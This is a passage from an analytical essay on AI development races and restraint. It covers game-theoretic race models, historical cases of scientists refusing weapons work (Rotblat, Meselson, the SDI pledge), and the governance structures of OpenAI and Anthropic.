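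*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. A higher score makes victory more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and a quantity called decisiveness sets how much a small lead is worth. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model reduces to the rule that safety equals the lead divided by enmity. When luck matters more, a team gains less by cutting safety, and the risk is usually lower. The result about information also changes. In one set of calculations with high enmity, public knowledge of everyone's capability was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness was above about 6. Below that, openness was safer because teams that found they were far apart competed less. But if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, both sides take fewer precautions, since each gets only part of the benefit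 of its own care.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time and decide when to use a risky technology. In this model, a close race is not always the worst case. If enmity is high, the most dangerous competitor may be a capable state that is somewhat behind, and the danger can fall when it catches up. The paper compares the state that is behind to a runner who can still win, but only by cutting a corner. Higher enmity never lowers the total risk. A safety improvement can raise the total risk by tempting states to use a technology they would otherwise have left alone, but past a certain level of safety, further improvements always lower it.

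These models mostly treat safety as something a developer gains by giving up performance, but safety research also needs time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a faster race gives researchers less time with AI systems at each level of capability before the next arrives. Researchers also get less work out of those systems, which matters if AI can help make AI safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing makes rivals more secretive and less able to cooperate on safety research.

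Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition shortens development. In the model, three companies race from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. They finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the pace for all three to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6 per cent. A rule that delayed them by no more than a year would lower it to 47 per cent.

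Acting together, the companies would accept another month's delay if it cut the accumulated hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which is the harm they expect from waiting. A company racing alone would want a cut of about 8.3 points, because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates and fears losing the commercial prize. That fear accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points. These figures are uncertain, because the 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at that speed. The calculation is better evidence that individual and joint incentives differ than of how much they differ.

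Under strict replaceability, rivals would make up all the speed lost when one company slows down. In Gan's main case, if one company slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow part of the way too. The industry gains some safety, but much less than it would from a common rule. With a smaller prize, though, rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by going faster.

Safety requirements have a similar partial effect. If every company had to use 25 per cent of its computing for safety instead of 5 per cent, all three would race harder, but the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that covers safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of development. Gan expects it to reduce some risks without slowing the race.

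Openness looks better here than it did in 2013. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. Knowing that a rival is close gives a company a reason to hurry, but hurrying can't give it a lead if all findings are shared. In practice, companies publish late and keep much secret, and foreign competitors can read whatever they publish.

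### When rivals can respond to each other

Whether companies would slow down voluntarily became a practical question in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several rival companies supported him. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

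In their model, each company can change speed at any moment and can see what the other has done. Safety advances at a steady rate, slower than development at full speed, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Suppose profits grow by 20 per cent a year if both companies race, and safety advances at half the speed of full-speed development. Keeping pace with safety then reduces each company's profit growth by 10 percentage points, so both are better off going slowly together if racing carries a risk of disaster above about 10 per cent a year.

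Even if both companies would be better off cooperating, they may not trust each other to do so. Fudenberg and Koh found that if the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the companies can hold each other to a safe pace because one that breaks away gains only a brief lead before the other responds. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium. Secrecy makes restraint harder, since a company that can hide its progress can build a longer lead before the other reacts. Knowing how far along a rival is therefore helps sustain restraint in this setting, which is nearly the reverse of the 2013 result.

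There is limited evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers in a game of at least five rounds. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

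The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful. They found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups, and people's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt others too. Every player was also in a race, so the experiment can't show how many would have played safe without one.

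### Whether talk of a race creates one

If racing and restraint can both sustain themselves, rivals' beliefs about each other matter. The LessWrong post *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* warns that governments might start racing sooner if they heard that a race was coming. Its author had asked people privately whether publishing it was wise. The post quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who reported a consensus among cadets and staff he had spoken with at West Point. They thought the US government would not try to prevent advanced AI, however risky, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

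In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated talk of an AI race and the race itself as separate sources of danger. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing its aim to lead the world in AI. In the 2013 model's terms, alarming talk can raise enmity or persuade the leading developer that its lead is smaller than it is. Either would lead that developer to take fewer precautions.

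A mistaken belief of this kind has driven an arms race before. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that in 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The build-up continued anyway, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

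In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh called the idea of a US–China race to decisive dominance a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article based on a paper he co-wrote, presents the evidence. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through the economy and does not mention artificial general intelligence. A national project to build such a system would require pooling computing power, and the state has made no concerted effort to do so. American companies have cited the race when asking for money and opposing rules. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in public funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 campaigners against a California bill on safety testing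 warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

This is good evidence that the story served the companies telling it, but there is less evidence that it has changed what China does. The article's most direct example is secondhand. A researcher who attended a conference in Shanghai recalled a Chinese participant saying that the US government's 2025 AI plan made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. The plan opens by announcing a race for "global dominance".

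One objection is that the United States and China are rivals whatever anyone calls their competition. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, criticises the American strategy but accepts that the competition is real. Stafford and colleagues describe how the United States has subsidised chip factories at home and restricted chip exports to China, while the Chinese state has invested heavily in making its own chips. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say their companies are pursuing general AI, though they spend far less on it than their American competitors. The three companies in Gan's calculation are racing for a commercial prize at home, and would do so even if nobody in Washington mentioned China.

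The rivalry is real, but the belief that whoever finishes first will dominate for good may be a fiction. States can compete over chips, exports and influence for decades without holding that belief, and by 2026 the United States and China were considering official talks on AI. A state that does hold it has far more reason to gamble on an unsafe system, even if its rival is only trying to automate factories.

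## Earlier refusals of weapons work: the atomic bomb, germ weapons and missile defence

Scientists tried to stop, or at least leave, weapons projects long before anyone worried about AI. We know how the three cases below turned out.

### Rotblat leaves the atomic bomb project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began as a race against Germany. Like the American missile build-up after 1961, it continued after the feared rival turned out to be no threat. Holdren writes in *Retrospective*, an obituary in the journal *Science*, that Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once this became clear.

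*Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) reprints Rotblat's explanation that he joined because the Allies needed a bomb, but only to threaten retaliation if Germany used one. He never imagined that they would drop it, even on Germany. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the same 1985 article, describes how events undermined this reasoning. At a dinner in March 1944, General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. The physicist Niels Bohr told Rotblat that he foresaw a nuclear arms race between East and West. By the end of 1944 it was evident that Germany had abandoned its own project, and Rotblat asked to go home.

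Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and over the years he heard several reasons why they stayed. The most common was curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought they could debate the use of the bomb after the test. Others believed it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these scientists with a social conscience were a minority, and that most were content to let other people decide how to use their work. So the curiosity and ambition of its staff can keep a military project going after the government's original reasons for it have gone.

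Rotblat's departure was a poor test of what refusal can do, because almost nobody heard why he had gone. Security officers had a file of allegations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that the allegations were worthless, but the officers still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so he let people think he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944, and the project tested a bomb less than seven months later, so it could clearly replace one physicist or do without him. (Whether that excuses the people who stayed is a separate moral question.) Nobody knows what a public walkout by several dozen leading physicists would have done.

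Joseph Rotblat moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from many countries discussed disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Forty years after leaving Los Alamos, he could not guarantee that he would act differently if a similar war came.

### The United States renounces germ weapons

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, got much further by lobbying the people in charge. In the summer of 1963 he took a temporary job at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and visited Fort Detrick, the army's germ-weapons centre. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons With Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark* (2019), he recalls asking why the army was making anthrax there. His guide answered that germ weapons were much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson soon realised that this was the best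 reason to get rid of them, because the United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so it had nothing to gain from pioneering a weapon of mass destruction that anybody could afford.

He and a colleague, John Edsall, collected the signatures of more than 5,000 scientists, Kramer (1966) reported at the time in *Scientists Consider and Act on Dangers*. Their letter urged President Lyndon Johnson to review American policy on chemical and biological weapons and not to use such weapons in Vietnam. The germ-weapons programme outlasted Johnson's presidency.

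Meselson planned the rest of his campaign methodically. Only the president could end the programme, so Meselson talked to the officials who would advise him, and he got science reporters around the country to write about germ weapons. He also studied the subject until he could beat the weapons' developers in public argument. He was lucky that Richard Nixon, after winning the 1968 election, appointed Henry Kissinger as his national security adviser. Kissinger had worked in the building next to Meselson's at Harvard, and they ate in the same lunch room. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Meselson describes running into Kissinger on an airport ramp and offering to write him some papers.

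Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. He added toxins, poisons produced by living things, in February 1970, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them. In his paper on toxins, Meselson borrowed a line from a *Washington Post* editorial about how the president could give up one horrible weapon only to embrace botulism. By Meselson's account, Kissinger said that this passage, on the president's credibility, had decided the matter. Meselson quotes the editorial differently in his two interviews, so the details may have changed in retelling. Ashton Carter also credited Meselson, saying at a symposium covered in Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson* (2018) that he was more responsible than anyone else in the world for the treaty that followed.

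It helped that no armed service wanted the weapons. The Air Force could not calculate how many planes it would need to kill a given number of people. The Army also wanted predictable results, and its own soldiers might catch the disease. The Navy needed clean ships. A separate army development command kept the programme alive with the help of friends in Congress, but its specialists rarely rose above colonel. Yet according to *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme had finally reached fruition, after 25 years, just when Nixon ended it. He gave up a real weapon, but one that a nuclear power could easily do without.

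Chemical weapons, by contrast, give an army an advantage over one that lacks them, because the opposing troops must wear masks and protective suits that slow them down. Meselson himself thought the United States should keep its chemical weapons until it could be fairly sure that the Soviet Union would give up its own. That required a treaty with compulsory inspections, which came about two decades later.

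### The Soviet violation

The Biological Weapons Convention began as a British proposal. States signed it in April 1972, and it was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction, according to CISSM (2019), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections.

The Soviet Union signed, and at the same time began a massive expansion of its own programme, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* recounts. It became the largest that any country has run. Alibek had been deputy director of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organisation at the centre of the programme, and in *Biohazard* he describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. The first major defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, did not reach the West until 1989, and Alibek followed in 1992. According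 to NDU Press (2016), the party leadership and the General Staff made the big decisions, and even Biopreparat's managers knew little about how they did so. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992 and ordered it to end, but *Soviet biological weapons program*, an encyclopedia entry, quotes two historians who concluded that his decree was ignored.

Later negotiators tried and failed to add inspections to the convention. Meselson largely blames the American drug makers' association, which assumed that its members would hate having inspectors in their factories. He asked the head of Merck, who said he would welcome inspectors, but by then the United States had pulled out of the talks. The chemical industry, by contrast, had supported the chemical treaty and lent staff to help design its inspections, partly because it wanted a better public image. Commercial interests therefore affected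 both treaties, even though the companies did not want to sell the weapons.

The American half of this story is a clear exception to the inevitability premise. Researchers helped persuade a government to abandon a working weapon, and the United States destroyed its stockpile within about three years. The Soviet half is the best evidence for the premise in any of these cases, because the government wanted the weapons and built them despite a legal ban. However, the Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, so it was not simply replacing work the Americans had given up. Meselson had also never expected perfect compliance. He thought a treaty would deter many countries and give others grounds to act against cheats, which the United States could hardly do while it was making anthrax itself.

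### The pledge against missile defence

In the mid-1980s American academics tried to withhold their labour and, above all, their good name from the government's missile defence programme. President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", aimed to build a space-based shield against nuclear missiles, and its managers were recruiting in universities. Physics Today reported that in June 1985 two Cornell physicists, David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund, began circulating a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". John Kogut, who helped organise a similar drive at the University of Illinois, argued in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that the project would make nuclear war more likely and offer only imaginary protection.

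By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, and Physics Today listed the Nobel laureates Philip Anderson, Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, Carlo Rubbia and Steven Weinberg among them. The signers included 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. Kogut later put the total at nearly 7,000. About 90 scientists signed an opposing statement, according to Sweet. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina shared the worries about missile defence but objected to pressure on colleagues who wanted to take the money.

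The pledge had little chance of working as a strike. In the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*, a spokesman said the programme had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals from universities in the first months of 1986 and could fund only 10 per cent. If half of those applicants had withdrawn, there would still have been five for every grant. The programme's chief scientist said the pledge would have no impact whatsoever, because most signers worked in irrelevant fields. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and a count of proposals doesn't measure their quality. But Gronlund also conceded that plenty of people were still willing to do the work.

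The organisers had a better answer to the objection that others would replace those who refused than the number of people who signed. They argued in the pledge, which the American Physical Society reproduces, that researchers who took part lent their institution's name to the programme when it needed prestige to win over Congress. A programme can replace a physicist who does calculations more easily than one with Weinberg's reputation.

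It is much harder to say whether this worked. Congress gave the programme less money than Reagan asked for, but it also had technical doubts, a budget deficit and an arms-control treaty to consider, and we can't tell from the number of signatures how much the pledge added. The United States kept working on other kinds of missile defence but never deployed the space-based shield. The Soviet collapse and the difficulty of the engineering are enough to explain that without the pledge.

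### Technologies that nobody built

Three cases are too few to show how often restraint succeeds. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, looked for more in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many at the time thought them inevitable. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust". Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never carried out. In a case involving AI itself, DARPA cancelled a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" in the early 1990s and moved the money to applied computing, such as modelling nuclear explosions. This took money away from general AI but hardly changed DARPA's military priorities. Maas has said that his full list has about 160 candidates, many of which need much more study.

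The research group AI Impacts uses a narrower test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody gave up substantial value because of harms that would mostly fall on others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, the group's list of results, had three investigated cases as of October 2023:

- geoengineering, with an estimated value of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century;
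- nuclear power in some countries, worth $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year;
- vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, which might have saved 100,000 to a million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Weapons appear only among the plausible cases that the group had not investigated.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces against them are weaker than we usually suppose. Her examples include human cloning and strep A vaccines. American regulators banned trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. She also lists nuclear and biological weapons, but adds that "maybe these just aren't useful", and the armed services would have agreed, at least about germ weapons.

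The obvious objection is that such lists select favourable cases. AI Impacts' stated method is to search for possible examples of restraint and then choose a promising one. That can refute the claim that restraint never happens, but it can't show how often it happens, and someone else could make a long list of dangerous technologies that people built anyway. Maas replies that our memories have the opposite bias. He argues that people remember the failures of arms control but forget the weapons that nobody built, and later writers assume those weapons would never have worked. He is probably right, but an opposite bias in memory doesn't make the lists a reliable guide to how often restraint happens.

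Nuclear weapons programmes are closer to a fair sample because there are few enough to count them all. Maas estimates that states undertook or considered about 31 to 38, and most of those states gave up. This does not show that moral concern is powerful, since some of the states that gave up relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. Across his whole survey, Maas found only a few cases in which restraint seemed to come from real concern about risk, treaty commitments, a country's standing or public pressure. In others, governments thought the technology was too expensive or would not work, or their departments were fighting each other.

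### How AI compares

Four conditions help to explain why restraint held in some places and not in others.

| | Military value | Ease of verification | Capable actors | Commercial demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1944 | Very high | None in wartime | One project close to success | None |
| Germ weapons, 1969 | Low for a nuclear power | Poor | Potentially many | None for the weapons |
| Missile defence, 1986 | Disputed | Good for tests in space, poor for laboratory work | Two superpowers | Government contracts only |
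| Advanced AI, 2026 | High | Good for large data centres, poor for software | Few at the frontier, many further back | Very high |

AI's military value makes restraint much harder. Few people in the military supported germ weapons, whereas armed forces want AI for many tasks, from sorting intelligence to steering drones. Scher and colleagues cite the international ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology before it exists, but armies lost little by giving up a weapon with one narrow use. Meselson thought treaties on war between robots might be much harder to get than the ones he had worked on, though he admitted he hadn't studied the question.

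His argument about cheapness applies better to AI. If a small group could design a plague with an AI system that runs on a few chips, the strongest states would lose most from the system's spread. They would have a selfish reason to keep it out of circulation, much as Nixon had one not to make mass destruction affordable. The argument gives them no reason to give up systems that only they can build.

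AI has an enormous number of civilian customers, and none of the three weapons had any. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) therefore compares limits on AI with environmental treaties as well as nuclear and biological ones, because countries that accept limits may give up short-term economic gains. Governments do sometimes turn down valuable technologies, such as nuclear power, but nuclear power is slow to make a profit. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* observes that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, so governments will find it harder to support strict rules. According to Maas, countries found it easier to abandon projects that were far from finished, had nothing profitable to sell in the meantime, and were controlled by a single institution. AI developers, by contrast, sell each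 version while they work on the next.

A treaty is easier to negotiate when only a few states can build a weapon, but Meselson's case for renouncing germ weapons depended on the prospect that many would otherwise get them. The few who are ahead can also spoil an agreement by trying to keep their lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews what researchers have learned from the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. One lesson is that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Another is that a new technology can briefly make radical proposals politically possible, even if most of them fail.

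AI is easier to verify than germ weapons in one respect, because the largest systems depend on physical equipment that inspectors can count. MIRI's treaty relies on there being only a handful of chip suppliers, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Hiding 100,000 chips is harder than hiding a germ-weapons plant, which can pass for a vaccine factory. Still, inspectors would have to work out what the chips were doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that AI may need closer monitoring than other technologies because the same equipment has many harmless uses. Governments may also refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres, which would leave a gap like the one that hid the Soviet laboratories.

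This advantage may not last. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. At the slowest rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips to train today would need about 400 in five years. At the fastest, it would need fewer than 30 in two years. Anybody with access to a dangerous model can also copy it onto an ordinary storage drive. Inspectors could watch Nixon's officials destroy a stockpile of anthrax, but a developer can't prove to a rival state that it has deleted every copy of a model.

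## OpenAI and Anthropic: companies founded to resist the profit motive

Rotblat and the scientists who signed the missile defence pledge refused to work on weapons they feared. The founders of OpenAI, and later those of Anthropic, also feared the AI they saw coming, but they decided to build it themselves, in organisations designed so that other aims could override profit. Both companies now lead the field and have raised vast sums from investors. Because each began with an aim other than profit and has since had many chances to earn more by abandoning it, they are the best test so far of the premise that AI will be built only for profit or war.

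### A charity that needed supercomputers

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, did not want Google to have the most powerful AI to itself. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reprints their opening statement, in which they promised to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They wrote that having no financial obligations would help them concentrate on doing good, and that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely".

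Hibbard argued in 2003 that whoever paid for the computers would choose what the AI was for. OpenAI in effect tried to find people who would pay and ask for nothing in return, but it did not find enough of them. Donors pledged a billion dollars and gave only about $130 million.

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, the company would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years. In the 2013 race model, this amounts to zero enmity towards such a rival. But the promise left OpenAI to decide which rivals qualified.

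The charter also committed OpenAI to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because OpenAI believed that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This commitment proved expensive. In March 2019 OpenAI announced that it would have to invest "billions of dollars in upcoming years" in computing, staff and supercomputers, and that no existing legal form let it raise the money while serving its mission. It therefore set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit.

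OpenAI's first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The cap determined who would get the profits beyond that limit, but it did little to change anyone's behaviour before then, because an investor whose stake had grown tenfold still had a strong reason to want it to grow tenfold again.

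The more important safeguard was that the nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion within months and committed many billions more over the next few years.

### The board removes Sam Altman

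On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to remove him and owed no duty to the investors.

Within days Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the deal looked doubtful without Altman. He was back in charge five days after his dismissal. Three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

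OpenAI's directors never cited a dangerous product as a reason for dismissing Altman, and a law firm that later reviewed the episode blamed a breakdown of trust. Some employees were presumably loyal to Altman, or had no confidence in a board that wouldn't explain itself. The common account, in which profit defeated safety, is therefore simpler than the facts. But the episode does show that a board's power to dismiss a chief executive is weak when the staff can leave for a backer with money and computers. The nonprofit kept all its formal powers, but its next board would have good reason to hesitate before using them.

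### The conversion of 2025

By 2024 the investors wanted ordinary shares. If OpenAI did not restructure, some could demand their money back, and the Japanese group SoftBank could reduce a very large investment if it had not done so by the end of 2025. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to become a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Under that plan the nonprofit would have received shares and done charitable work but no longer run the business.

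Former employees, charities and Musk all objected. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had more leverage, because they are responsible for keeping charitable assets in charitable use and could have gone to court. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that ended the nonprofit's control. The conversion went through in October, after the two attorneys general had obtained several conditions:

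- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns.
- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own standards.
- The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board, but may observe its meetings.

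These are real powers, and the Foundation would probably have lost them without the public objections and the two state officials. That counts against the inevitability premise. The investors, however, got what they had wanted most, an end to the caps. The Foundation gave up its claim on all profits above the caps in exchange for about 26 per cent of the company and rights to more shares later. Whether this was a good bargain depends on how valuable AI becomes, because a claim on profits beyond a hundredfold return is worth an enormous amount if AI transforms the economy as OpenAI's founders predicted, but little if OpenAI turns into an ordinary successful company.

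OpenAI's mission statement had also been changing. Fortune (2026) traced it through the company's tax filings, starting with early versions that repeated the line about financial return. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) notes that the 2024 version was cut to a single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity and no longer mentions safety. The scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune that this would make it hard to hold either board accountable for safety. The conditions of October 2025 partly address this concern because they explicitly cover safety, but they bind the company through an agreement with state officials, not through its stated purpose.

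According to Euronews (2026), the principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 also no longer include the promise to help a rival. Altman wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy is to share the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring. That view may be sensible, but it is also much easier for a company that sells AI to accept than a duty to stop competing.

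### A foundation worth $167 billion

On 1 December 2026 the *New York Times* reported on the Foundation's first tax filing since the conversion. According to the figures relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in company equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. This made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation. It gave about $41 million in grants that year, roughly one four-thousandth of its year-end assets, though it had owned the shares for only the last two months. Its priorities include disease research and reducing the harms of AI.

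Few charities have had so much to give away, and a pure profit-seeker would not have created this one. But the Foundation's fortune is almost entirely a stake in the company it has to restrain. If its safety committee halted an important release, its endowment would lose value and it would have less to spend on curing diseases. Even a conscientious director could hesitate for that reason. When the new structure began, the Foundation and the company also had almost the same board members, so one board was unlikely to oppose the other.

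Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018 and now owns a competing AI company, sued to enforce the original promise, arguing that Altman had abandoned the humanitarian mission. A federal jury rejected his claims in 2026, according to a caption in Grinstein (2026), *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*. As a competitor, Musk was always an awkward person to defend the mission, and his defeat leaves the two attorneys general as the outsiders best placed to enforce what remains of it.

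Their conditions may soon come under strain. On 8 June 2026 OpenAI revealed that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing but had not made a final decision on timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put the company's value at $852 billion. By December OpenAI had moved the listing to the first half of 2027. It had also cut its current fundraising target from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion because investors showed less interest than it expected, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports. In June, one critic of the structure had told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the structure made it difficult to list at a reasonable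 price. So far there is no sign that the Foundation's powers caused the delay, but the shortage of investors gives OpenAI an obvious reason to reconsider anything that deters them.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's seven founders, including siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI to build a company that put safety more clearly first, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Anthropic, which they started in 2021, is a public benefit corporation rather than another charity. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

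That legal form allows directors to be careful but doesn't oblige them to be. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explained the difference using Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong man to run a public forum, he had offered so much money that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interest too. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue directors for striking the balance badly, and the people whom the company might harm can't. Existing listed public benefit corporations, such as the spectacle maker Warby Parker, are far smaller than Anthropic, and none has faced a comparable conflict between its purpose and its revenue.

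Anthropic therefore added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and hold a special share that lets them elect directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes an original design in which the number of directors they choose would rise over time. By October 2026 they were entitled to choose four of seven. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that this rather opaque body could also stop company decisions.

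The Trust's majority was weaker than it sounds. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, LessWrong contributor loops (2026) examined the company's certificate of incorporation that month and found that one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant. Its directors therefore held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break a tie. The agreement that governs the Trust is not public. Fortune had reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement.

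Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing on 1 June 2026, a week before OpenAI announced its own filing. The public version of October 26, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out a new structure with five kinds of share:

| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires | Yes |
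| F | The co-founders, through one company | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | The Trust | Elects most of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The seven founders outvote everyone else on general matters, including the choice of directors the Trust doesn't elect, so outside investors can't elect any director against the founders' wishes. If most of the founders leave, their special share disappears. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the remaining board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

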